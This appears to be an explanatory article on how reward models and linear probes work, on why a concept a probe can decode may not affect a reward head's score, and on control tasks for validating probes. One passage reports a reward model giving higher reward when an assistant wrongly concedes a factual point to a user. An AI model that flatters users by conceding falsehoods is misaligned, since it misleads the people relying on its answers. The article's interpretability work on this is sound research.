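# Concepts that linear probes find and reward heads ignore

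## Reward models, linear probes and the difference between encoding and use

A reward model is a language model that developers train to give each response a single score that predicts how much people would like it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal numbers to see whether those numbers predict some concept, such as "this answer is false". A reward model can contain information about a concept without that information affecting its scores. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a reward model scores two fluent replies, one naming Canberra and the other Sydney. A probe on the model's internal numbers classifies the Sydney reply as false, and does equally well on thousands of other answers it wasn't trained on. Yet the reward model gives both replies the same score.

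The Australian case is an illustration, and reward models often do penalise falsehood. In one test from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which asked for the capital of Italy, adding "GA" after "Rome" (which turns it into a town in Georgia) lowered the reward. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes wrong answers from models told to make subtle factual errors, and its results suggest that reward models are good at catching these planted errors, and better at it than at catching natural ones. Other results point the opposite way. Riggs, in *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, found that an older reward model with about 7 billion parameters gave much higher reward when the assistant wrongly conceded a factual point to the user. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that cutting off part of a reasoning problem changed the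 scores of its solutions less than any other alteration tried, which is hard to explain if the scores depend on whether the solution answers the problem. These tests measure only outputs, so they don't show whether the models represented the errors internally.

### How a reward model computes its score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state, with the symbol h. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that interpretability researchers often study, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens' hidden states, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the token's own state. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to the running total, so Nadaf (2026),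 in *reward-lens*, a software library for taking reward models apart, can write the final hidden state as a sum:

h_final = h_embed + (attention output + MLP output, summed over all layers)

Here h_embed is the token's vector as it enters the network. Because layers only add to the total, whatever an early layer contributes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns the final hidden state into one number for every token in its vocabulary, some 50,000 of them. To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and swap that layer for one with a single output. This is the reward head, and it computes

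r = w_r · h + b

where w_r is a vector of weights, one per entry of h, and b is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the products. The head takes the hidden state of the last token, usually a special marker for the end of the text. In this kind of network a token's state can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the last one is the only place where the whole response can be represented.

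The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response people preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the two responses' scores into the probability that A beats B, σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training minimises −log σ(r_A − r_B), with A as the preferred response. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two responses to a question about what mitochondria do. One says briefly that they generate energy and scores 1.23. The other says at length that they make proteins and scores −0.92. The difference of 2.15 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 that people prefer the short, correct response, and to a loss of 0.11. If the annotators had preferred the other response, the loss would have been 2.26, and training would have pushed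 the two scores towards each other.

The constant b cancels in the difference, so the loss depends only on the gap between scores. The loss also doesn't include the annotator's reasons for preferring a response. The protein answer is both wrong and wordy, and as Huo and colleagues point out, we can't tell from its low score which fault the model detected. Training normally adjusts the layers as well as the head, but the layers start with what they learned from predicting general text. Much of that is irrelevant to which response an annotator chose, and the preference loss doesn't push the head to put weight on it.

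Developers then use the score to shape a policy, the language model that writes the responses. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n candidates and the user receives the highest-scoring one. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead changes the policy's weights so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. Some reward models score single steps of reasoning. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) had policies write five candidate continuations at every step of a mathematics problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose by up to about 75 per cent in relative terms for standard mathematical models, but fell by up to 14 per cent for models that reason at length before answering. In all of these procedures, the reward model influences the policy's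 output only through the score. If the answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" score the same, neither best-of-n sampling nor PPO favours the true one, even if a probe can clearly separate them.

### How a linear probe works

A probe for a yes-or-no concept estimates the probability that the concept applies as σ(w_c · h + b_c), where h is the model's hidden state at a chosen layer and token. To fit the probe, the researcher runs labeled texts through the model, stores h for each one, and finds the w_c and b_c that best predict the labels. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then judges the probe by its performance on examples not used to fit it.

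For correctness, Huo and colleagues fitted their probes on 12,996 responses with human ratings and tested them on 1,038 others. With two classes, accuracy ranged from 58.8 to 74.5 per cent across the reward models and ordinary chat models they examined. Two reward models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, both scored 74.5. That may be the share of the more common label in the test set, in which case those two probes had found nothing. A probe's score therefore needs a baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) compares its probe with prompt length. The probe takes the hidden state at the end of a programming task, before the model has written any code, and predicts whether the code will pass its tests. On held-out tasks it reached an AUC of 0.881, meaning that a randomly chosen success outranked a randomly chosen failure 88 per cent of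 the time, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. Control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones, guard against a different error, a probe that merely memorises.

The reward head w_r · h + b and the probe w_c · h + b_c are both linear readouts of one vector, but the reward head's weights are fit to preference labels and the probe's to concept labels. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses this parallel in its experimental design, with a probe and the language model's own output layer as two branches from a single run. A probe can also be turned into a reward head. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a reward head initialized from a linear probe finished 7 points ahead of a freshly initialized one in a 4-billion-parameter model, where the training pairs were too few to reach the optimum. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the two finished within 0.3 points of each other.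 A linear readout learns whatever separates its training examples, even if that isn't the intended feature. Another head in the same study had learned to distinguish human authors from models, and its scores tended to go against the correct labels on a benchmark where models had written both responses.

Readouts from the same hidden states can thus disagree sharply. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) invented 60 users with likes and dislikes along ten concepts, had them judge the same 1,200 responses, and stored the Skywork model's last-token hidden states. A direction fitted to one user's choices predicted 91 per cent of that user's held-out choices, while the model's own reward head predicted 48 per cent, about chance. This is the closest measured result to the Australian case, but much of the head's failure follows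 from the design. In 37 per cent of the distinct response pairs, users disagreed about which response was better, and a single score cannot match both preferences. Even a head that rewarded one of the concepts heavily would be wrong about every user who disliked it. So the experiment shows that the hidden states carry the concepts in linear form, but not how much weight the head gives them. On real preference data the gap was much smaller. A new direction fitted to the pooled choices of 200 people predicted 67 per cent of held-out pairs, against 64 per cent for the built-in head.

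### Decodable and used

A concept is decodable if a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the hidden state on new data. It is used if changing its representation, and nothing else, changes the output. A concept can have either property, both or neither. Decodability is correlational, so more data can settle it, but establishing use takes an intervention on the model, or at least an argument about what an intervention would do, because use is causal.

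- Decodable and used: response length in some reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that length bias lies along a roughly linear direction in the hidden state, and that removing the direction reduces the bias.
- Decodable but not used: the truth of the answer about Australia, if the score stays put when the representation of truth changes.
- Used but not decodable by the tested probe: some tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with function vectors, which are vectors that make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model they steered the output although three different decoders, one of them a two-layer probe, had failed to find the answer.
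- Neither decodable nor used: the result of a coin toss that took place after the response was written.

The qualifier "by the tested probe" matters in the function-vector result. If altering a representation changes the output, the later layers are extracting something from it, and a probe as powerful as those layers could in principle do the same. A failed probe shows only that one kind of readout failed on one set of data.

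Most real examples of concepts that are decodable but not used have weaker evidence than the definition requires. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes policies that gave the same verdict in every case after reinforcement learning, while a probe from before that training still separated the cases. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), two policies did worse at their task than random play, yet probes recovered the state of the task from their activations with accuracies of 0.78 and 0.90. A constant verdict is good evidence that the concept no longer decides the verdict on those inputs, but the concept could still have an effect too small to change the answer. A policy that plays poorly may be using the information badly rather than ignoring it.

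### Presence, reading and earlier use

Whether a reward model uses a concept involves three questions: whether the hidden state encodes the concept, whether the reward head reads it there, and whether an earlier layer already used it. A successful probe shows only that the hidden state encodes the concept. Because the head is linear, whether it reads the concept depends largely on the geometry of w_r and the final hidden state.

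Use of a concept in an earlier layer is the hardest to detect. Suppose a middle layer compares "Sydney" with what the network has stored about Australia, finds a mismatch, and adds a general signal of poor quality to the running total. The head lowers the score in response to that signal. The original representation of falsehood may still be present in the final hidden state, where a probe finds it but the head gives it no weight. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this "leftover" information. Deleting it at the last layer would not change the score, so anyone who looked only there would wrongly conclude that truth had not affected the score.

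Nadaf's measurements on the Skywork model show that a component's direct contribution to the score is a poor guide to how much the score depends on it. The final hidden state is a sum of the components' outputs, so the score is also a sum, and each component's direct contribution is easy to compute. For one pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, the MLPs of the last three layers contributed most, with 5.60 reward units from the last layer. Nadaf also used activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input and measures the change in score. By this measure the first layers mattered most. Patching the first layer's MLP moved the score by 30.31 units, while patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Across all 64 components, the rankings by direct contribution and by patching effect were negatively correlated (−0.445). Nadaf tested only one pair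 for each quality, and disturbing the first layer disturbs every later layer, so the large early effects do not show where in the model any particular concept affects the score.

A language model can also represent a concept in components that don't affect its output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which components build the representation that a probe detects and which produce the text. In two model families, the two sets did not overlap causally. If this holds widely, a model can compute a concept that is easy to decode but has no influence on what it writes.

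### The probing debate, 2016 to 2022

The distinction between encoding and use comes from natural language processing. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016 to 2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length, and found many that they did. It was less clear what these findings meant. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that a probe can do well by memorising word identities, and that Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to expose this. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed measuring how easily a property can be extracted, instead of whether it can be extracted at all.

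In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether models use the properties that probes find. Their method, amnesic probing, removes a property from the hidden states and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In 2022, Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued that probing classifiers are unreliable both for detecting concepts and for removing them. Belinkov's review of the same year, *Probing Classifiers*, collected the criticisms of probing and remains a standard reference for the point that high probe accuracy does not imply causal relevance. Researchers are still studying the question in language models, and *Lagged Coupling* (2026) argues that internal representations become readable before they become causal.

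Reward models make it somewhat easier to ask whether a model uses the information it encodes. Nadaf notes that a reward model outputs one number instead of a distribution over some 50,000 tokens, that preference pairs supply ready-made comparisons, and that the final hidden state affects the score along an exactly known direction, the reward head's weight vector w_r.

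## How a linear head can ignore a concept that its input contains

The reward head multiplies the final hidden state by a single weight vector, so we can work out exactly which changes to the hidden state affect the score. Suppose an edit to the response moves h by a vector δ. The score then changes by

w_r · (h + δ) − w_r · h = w_r · δ

which is zero whenever δ is orthogonal to w_r, however long δ is. The vectors orthogonal to w_r make up the head's null space. It has d − 1 dimensions if h has d entries, which means 4,095 of 4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model such as Skywork's. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, use the same fact in reverse: if a linear readout gives two texts the same output, their hidden states can differ only in directions orthogonal to the readout's weights. The output layer of an ordinary language model discards much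 less. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, examined the smallest GPT-2 model, whose output layer maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens, and found only about a dozen dimensions with almost no direct effect on the output.

A linear head's large null space lets it ignore many concepts, but a given concept's direction may not lie in that space. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine with w_r of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016, so a concept that moves h a long way could still change the score. In practice, "ignored" has to mean that w_r · δ is small compared with the usual score gaps between responses.

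### A toy example

Take a hidden state with only two entries. Let q be how well written a response is, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let c be +1 if the response is true and −1 if it is false. Both values of c are equally common, and q and c are independent. The network stores them as

h = (q + c, c)

The second entry is c itself, so the probe (0, 1) classifies every response correctly.

Two responses, one true and one false, are equally well written, with q = 0.5. Their hidden states are (1.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). A reward head with weights (2, −2) gives both a score of 1. Its score is always 2(q + c) − 2c = 2q, which doesn't depend on truth. A head with weights (2, 0) gives the true response 3 and the false one −1, because its score is 2q + 2c.

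An auditor who judged these heads by their cosine with the probe would get both wrong. The cosine is −0.71 for (2, −2), which looks like a strong penalty on truth, and 0 for (2, 0), which looks like indifference. The right comparison is with how h moves when c changes. If c goes from −1 to +1 and q stays fixed, h moves by (2, 2). This vector, Δμ, is the shift in the mean hidden state between matched inputs, which differ only in the concept.

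| Reward head w_r | Score | Cosine with the probe | w_r · Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 2q | −0.71 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2q + 2c | 0 | 4 |

The weight of −2 on the second entry subtracts truth from the first entry, which mixes truth with quality. If annotators choose by quality alone, preferring A to B with probability σ(2q_A − 2q_B), then (2, −2) is the head that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses an equivalent example to criticise methods that explain image classifiers by their weights. The signal lies along (1, 0), an irrelevant distractor lies along (1, 1), and the best weights are (1, −1). If the distractor rotates, the best weights rotate with it, even though the signal hasn't moved. The same thing happens when neuroscientists fit linear decoders to brain scans. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding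 Models* (2018) describes a voxel, a small block of brain tissue, that carries no information about the stimulus. The decoder still gives it a negative weight because it shares noise with an informative voxel.

### The probe's direction and the concept's direction

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains this for neural networks in general, using two terms from neuroimaging. The pattern is the direction in which hidden states move when the concept changes, and the difference of means, Δμ, estimates it. The filter is the set of weights that best recovers the concept, and is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. In the toy example, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Σ⁻¹Δμ = (0, 2), which is the probe's direction. The pattern and filter are guaranteed to point in the same direction only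 if the hidden states vary equally in every direction, which real ones don't.

Standard ways to measure how much a readout relies on a direction v include taking the gradient of the output along v, deleting the component along v, and swapping that component with one from a different example. Fel and colleagues prove that for a linear readout with weights w, all of these measures are zero exactly when w · v = 0. The proof holds for any v, so these measures test whether a head ignores the concept only if v is the pattern. A head can be orthogonal to the filter and still respond to the concept, as (2, 0) does. Deleting the filter's direction from h can mislead in a similar way, which matters for the removal experiments in later sections.

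The choice of direction affects results in practice. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They added a penalty for relying on the background and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On top of a frozen image encoder, a penalty along the filter gave about 61 per cent with a linear readout and 63 per cent with a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as they turned the direction towards the difference of means, and levelled off around it. This is indirect evidence about audits of reward models, because the model classified images and the penalty acted during training. But it does show that the gap between the two directions is not limited to two-dimensional examples.

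The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder, which detects a feature, acts as a filter, and the decoder, which writes the feature back, acts as a pattern. Nadaf's library estimates a feature's effect on the reward as w_r · d, where d is the feature's decoder direction. By this argument, the decoder direction is the right one to use, rather than the encoder direction.

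### Why the inputs have to match

Because the head is linear, w_r · Δμ equals the average score of the responses with the concept minus the average score of those without it. If the two groups differ in other ways, the result includes those differences too. Suppose that true responses in the toy data are also better written, so that q averages 0.5 among the true ones and −0.5 among the false. The difference of means becomes (3, 2), and w_r · Δμ is 2 for the head (2, −2), even though that head ignores truth. If q instead averages −1 among true responses and +1 among false ones, the difference is (0, 2), and w_r · Δμ is 0 for the head (2, 0), even though that head rewards truth.

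Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, produced this error on purpose. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with an open reward model. A comparison of average scores showed a penalty for beginning with a vowel, and the penalty grew with the share of misspelled words. The first letter itself presumably has no effect on the model's score.

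A language model can rewrite each review to change its first letter and isolate that letter's effect, but it may change other things too. GPT-4o also corrected typos without being asked. One misspelled review that began with a vowel scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. Reber and colleagues rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, then compared the two rewrites. Both had clean spelling and scored −5.6, and across the dataset the estimated effect stayed near zero however many typos they had added. The method relies on the rewriter making the same kinds of stray changes in both directions, and on the effect of those changes adding to the effect of the attribute. On popular reward models, it estimated much smaller effects of length than comparing averages did, which suggests that part of the reported length bias comes from unmatched data.

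Reber and colleagues recorded only scores, but the same pairs of texts could also be used to compare hidden states. For facts, a one-word swap such as "Canberra" for "Sydney" gives a nearly matched pair, though it changes the city as well as the truth value. An auditor can balance this out by adding questions to which Sydney is the right answer, such as which Australian city is the largest. Checking w_r · δ for every pair as well as the average is also useful, because a reward model that raises the score for half the pairs and lowers it for the other half can have an average effect of zero.

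A score difference of zero doesn't show whether the model encodes the concept, so checking that still requires the hidden states. If Δμ is long but w_r · Δμ is near zero, the final hidden state encodes the concept and the head ignores it.

### How training leads a head to ignore a concept

Preference data call for only some of what pretraining leaves in the hidden state. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive what a training step does to the head. If the hidden states stay fixed, a step on one preference pair moves w_r by

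η · σ(r_rejected − r_chosen) · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate. The middle factor is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, so pairs it already ranks confidently have little effect. The head moves only along the difference between the two hidden states, and whatever the two responses share contributes nothing. Reward model training usually changes the hidden states as well, which the formula leaves out, but the predictions that Razin and colleagues drew from it held up in experiments where all the weights were free to change.

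A head can therefore come to ignore a concept in two ways. If the responses in the training pairs often differ in the concept but annotators don't care about it, any weight on the concept makes the predictions worse, and training pushes w_r · Δμ towards zero. If the responses in a pair never differ in the concept, for instance because both are always in English, training leaves that part of w_r at its starting value. The effect of French on the head's score then depends on the initialisation and on whatever features French shares with other concepts. An auditor who tests only on data like the training data can't tell these cases apart, and in the second case the head may respond to the concept on new data.

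Reward models do respond to some concepts that preference data leave unsettled. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama differ systematically in their values from those built on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

Information about the prompt is a special case. A constant added to both rewards cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, and it can be a different constant for each prompt. Write the score of response a to prompt x as

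r(x, a) = s(x, a) + g(x)

where g(x) depends on the prompt alone. Then r(x, a) − r(x, b) = s(x, a) − s(x, b), and g has vanished from the loss. A reward model could add 100 points to every answer about chemistry and its training loss would stay the same, as would its accuracy on preference pairs and its choices in best-of-n sampling. The loss therefore doesn't say whether the head should ignore the topic of the prompt or weight it heavily. A correlation between a concept and the score across different prompts may reflect nothing but g(x), so the matched inputs should share a prompt.

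Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and one reply says Canberra while the other says Sydney. A probe may find in the final hidden state both what the user asked and that the capital is Canberra, but these facts about the prompt are the same for both replies, so they cancel when the rewards are compared. To tell which reply is true, the model has to compare the named city with the correct one. A linear head can't make that comparison, because it can only add a term for the prompt and a term for the reply. An earlier layer has to make it and write the result into h.

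Even when annotators care about a concept, a reward head may learn a correlated feature instead. If false answers in the preference data nearly always sound hesitant, a head that rewards a confident tone will fit the data about as well as one that rewards truth. It will score the Canberra and Sydney replies the same, because both are equally confident. In the bird experiment of Fel and colleagues, the background perfectly predicted the species across 2,066 training images. Ordinary training of the whole network reached only 51.6 per cent accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Yet when they froze the encoder and penalised reliance on the background, the readout did nearly as well as one trained on balanced images. The encoder had already represented the birds well enough, but without the penalty the loss did not favour a readout that used them over one that used the background.

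### Concepts used before the final layer

A change to the toy example shows how an earlier layer can use a concept that the head ignores. Suppose the state at some middle layer is (q, c), with quality and truth in separate entries. A later MLP subtracts 1 from the first entry whenever c is −1 and leaves c unchanged. The final hidden state is then (q, 1) for a true response and (q − 1, −1) for a false one. The head (2, 0) scores the false response 2 points lower than a true one with the same q.

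Deleting the second entry at the final layer changes no score, but deleting it before the MLP acts removes the penalty for falsehood. The test with matched inputs gives the right answer because it runs the whole network on both versions of the text. The final Δμ is therefore (1, 2), which includes the drop in quality that the MLP caused, and w_r · Δμ is 2. Multiplying w_r by a direction from the middle layer, here (0, 1), gives the wrong answer because it measures only the direct path from that layer to the head and omits the effect of the later layers.

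Such a shortcut could miss most of a real reward model's computation. Nadaf projected the hidden states of the Skywork model onto w_r at every layer and found that the gap between the preferred and the rejected response reached half its final size, on average, about 90 per cent of the way through the network. When he patched components on a pair of responses that differed in correctness, the largest effects came from attention in layers 9, 11 and 14 of 32, at 13 to 16 reward units each. The largest direct contributions again came from the last few MLPs. These results are consistent with middle layers comparing an answer with stored facts and late layers turning the result into a score. But one pair is weak evidence, and patching a component replaces everything it carries, not just information about truth.

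### Normalisation and more complicated heads

So far the score has been a linear function of the final hidden state, but real models normalise that state before applying the head. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales each entry by a learned constant. Llama models use a version that skips the subtraction. Because of the division, a change that has zero weight in w_r can still affect the score by making h longer. For example, if the head is (1, 0) and, for simplicity, we normalise h by dividing it by its length, the state (3, 0) scores 3/3 = 1, while (3, 4) scores 3/5 = 0.6.

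Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the last layer of language models that write almost entirely into the dimensions that the output layer discards. These neurons lengthen the hidden state, which causes the normalisation to shrink all the token scores together. This makes the model less confident but has little effect on which token scores highest. To test this, they removed each neuron's normal activity, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its scale held fixed. Fixing the scale removed most of the effect for some of these neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found the same behaviour in GPT-2 Medium.

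Both studies looked at language models, where shrinking every token's score by the same factor preserves the order of the tokens. A reward model normalises each response separately, so the scores of two responses can shrink by different factors and their order can change. In the example above, (3, 4) scores 0.6 and (2, 0) scores 1, although the head rewards only the first coordinate, which is larger in (3, 4). An auditor can avoid this by taking h after normalisation, where the score is exactly linear in h.

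Some reward models, such as ArmoRM, the second model that Nadaf analysed, have several objectives. ArmoRM computes 19 scores from the final hidden state, for different qualities of a response, and combines them with weights that a small gating network derives from the prompt. For any one prompt the weights are fixed, so the head again amounts to a single vector and ignores 4,095 dimensions. The ignored dimensions vary with the prompt, so the model may use a concept on coding questions and ignore it in casual chat. Nadaf takes the plain average of the 19 weight vectors as an approximate w_r, which can hide a concept's effect on particular prompts. If one objective rewards a concept by 1 point and another penalises it by 1, their average is 0, but a prompt that weights them 0.9 and 0.1 gives the concept an effect of 0.8. Gating also means that information about the prompt no longer simply cancels,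 because it changes how much each quality of the response counts.

A nonlinear head can use information that a linear probe can't read. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The MLP reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20 per cent. In other training runs, the network happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. This gap can't arise with a linear output layer, because a linear probe could give any answer the layer gives.

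## What probe accuracy shows, and the control tasks that test it

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the hidden states, and even a linear probe can fit random labels if it has few enough training examples. For hidden states with d entries, the probe has d weights and a constant, so it has d + 1 adjustable numbers. Suppose d + 1 responses have hidden states that do not all lie on one hyperplane, and each response is randomly given a target of +1 or −1. Setting w_c · h + b_c equal to the target for every response gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, and these always have a solution. With 4,096 entries, a probe can therefore fit random labels perfectly on 4,097 such responses, and many probing datasets are smaller than that. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 750 problems and hidden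 states of 5,120 entries, so accuracy on its training examples would have been uninformative.

Researchers therefore score probes on held-out examples. A probe can't succeed on these by memorising single examples, but it can still memorise things that recur in both the training and held-out sets, such as a word or the name of a city. The split can also distort the score. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sam Marks scrambled a language model's weights and found that a probe for true statements then scored below 50 per cent on held-out data. Marks thinks this probably happened because mentioning India, for example, had no correlation with truth in the whole dataset. If the training statements about India happened to be mostly true, the held-out ones had to be mostly false, so a probe that had learned to associate India with truth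 would get most of them wrong.

### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise about words. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe takes a word's hidden state and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Many English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe could do well by identifying each word and memorising its usual tag, even if the network represented no grammar.

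To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as the real tags. Every occurrence of the word then got that tag, whatever the context. "Run" might count as an adjective in both "a run" and "they run". They trained the same kind of probe on these labels and tested it on new sentences. The network can't have learned the random tags from text, so the probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. For words that never occurred in training, it can only guess. The measure they proposed is

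probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied it to ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using linear probes and MLP probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table gives their results in per cent, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns where necessary. The untrained network is recurrent, has random weights and takes ELMo's word vectors as input.

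| Probe and hidden states | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| MLP, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, ELMo layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On layer 1 the linear and MLP probes are equally accurate, but the MLP also gets 92.8 per cent of the random tags right. Its low selectivity shows that it could have memorised the real tags, though not that it did. It didn't need most of that capacity, because when Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, control accuracy fell to 80.6 per cent while part-of-speech accuracy stayed at 97.2. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help. The larger MLP also often mistagged words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns,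 an error the linear probe made much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them itself. If so, its answer reflects the probe's own computation rather than ELMo's.

Ranking layers 1 and 2 by selectivity instead of accuracy also reverses their order. Probes on layer 1 are 0.6 points more accurate on parts of speech, which earlier studies had taken as a sign that layer 1 represents them better, but probes on layer 2 are 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being easier to read close to the input, which lets probes on layer 1 rely on it more. Results from the untrained network fit this explanation, since its probes nearly match layer 2's on parts of speech but are 10 points more accurate on the control task.

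### Does control accuracy measure the probe?

Accuracy on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang describe the task as one that only the probe itself can learn. In their own table, the same linear probe scores from 65 to 76 per cent on the control task, depending on which hidden states it reads. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a similar dependence in the smallest GPT-2. Replacing the model's trained weights with random ones lowered an MLP probe's control accuracy from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent, and a linear probe's from 48.8 to 35.8.

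Li and colleagues found that two tests of how much a probing method learns on its own disagreed. They compared linear and MLP probes with a third method, which trains a prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. On the trained network, the prefix method's selectivity was 19.8 points, against 24.4 for the MLP probe and 40.8 for the linear probe, so it was the worst by Hewitt and Liang's measure. But on the random network, where there is little linguistic knowledge to extract, it reached only 13.1 per cent on the real task, against 47.9 for the MLP probe and 38.8 for the linear probe, so by this test it learned the least on its own. Selectivity subtracts control accuracy, so it penalises a method for reading word identity well, even though the hidden states do contain word identity.

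Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, can be negative. In Pythia, a family of open language models, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* found negative selectivity for two syntactic properties, a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree and its distance from the word it depends on. The probes learned labels assigned to words at random better than they learned the real ones. Word identity is easy to read from Pythia's hidden states, which inflates the control accuracy, so the negative result doesn't show that Pythia lacks the syntactic information. For this reason, selectivity is best reported with both accuracies.

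Another defence is to keep the words associated with each label from appearing in both training and test data, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (discussed below) does, so that memorising them doesn't help the probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how language models count the characters in a word, argues that control tasks don't fit its setting because token identity alone would give a probe no basis for its answer.

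### Controls for whole responses

Hewitt and Liang's control task can't be applied directly to a reward model. A probe on the last token reads one hidden state per response, and each response usually occurs once, so there is no repeated word to attach a random label to. A common substitute is to shuffle the labels among the examples. But the training labels then have no connection to the test labels, so the control probe's expected accuracy is at chance however much it can memorise, and subtracting it is the same as subtracting a constant. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses a control of this kind and acknowledges that it does not measure probe capacity. The study instead limits capacity by using only probes from the same linear family as the model's own forecasting heads. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes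 control tasks simply as random labels for inputs, and omits the word types that let the original task measure memorisation.

Shuffled labels are still useful for catching leaks between training and test data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd or even. Its control swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, so a probe can still use any link between labels and position. Control accuracy stayed at the level that position alone would give, while nearly all the probes trained on the real labels reached 99.9 per cent or more.

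Random labels can measure memorisation only if they depend on something that recurs. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They patched each hidden state from a chain into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They trained a probe to predict this outcome from the hidden state. Patching in states from early in a chain produced correct answers more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting a state's position in the chain.

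Two controls test how much of the probe's accuracy comes from position. The first gives every state at the same position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can memorise positions. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe had an AUC of 0.84, against 0.62 and 0.55 for the controls, so position explains only a small part of the result. On one task with Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probe reached only 0.52, slightly below the control with random position labels, so it found almost nothing.

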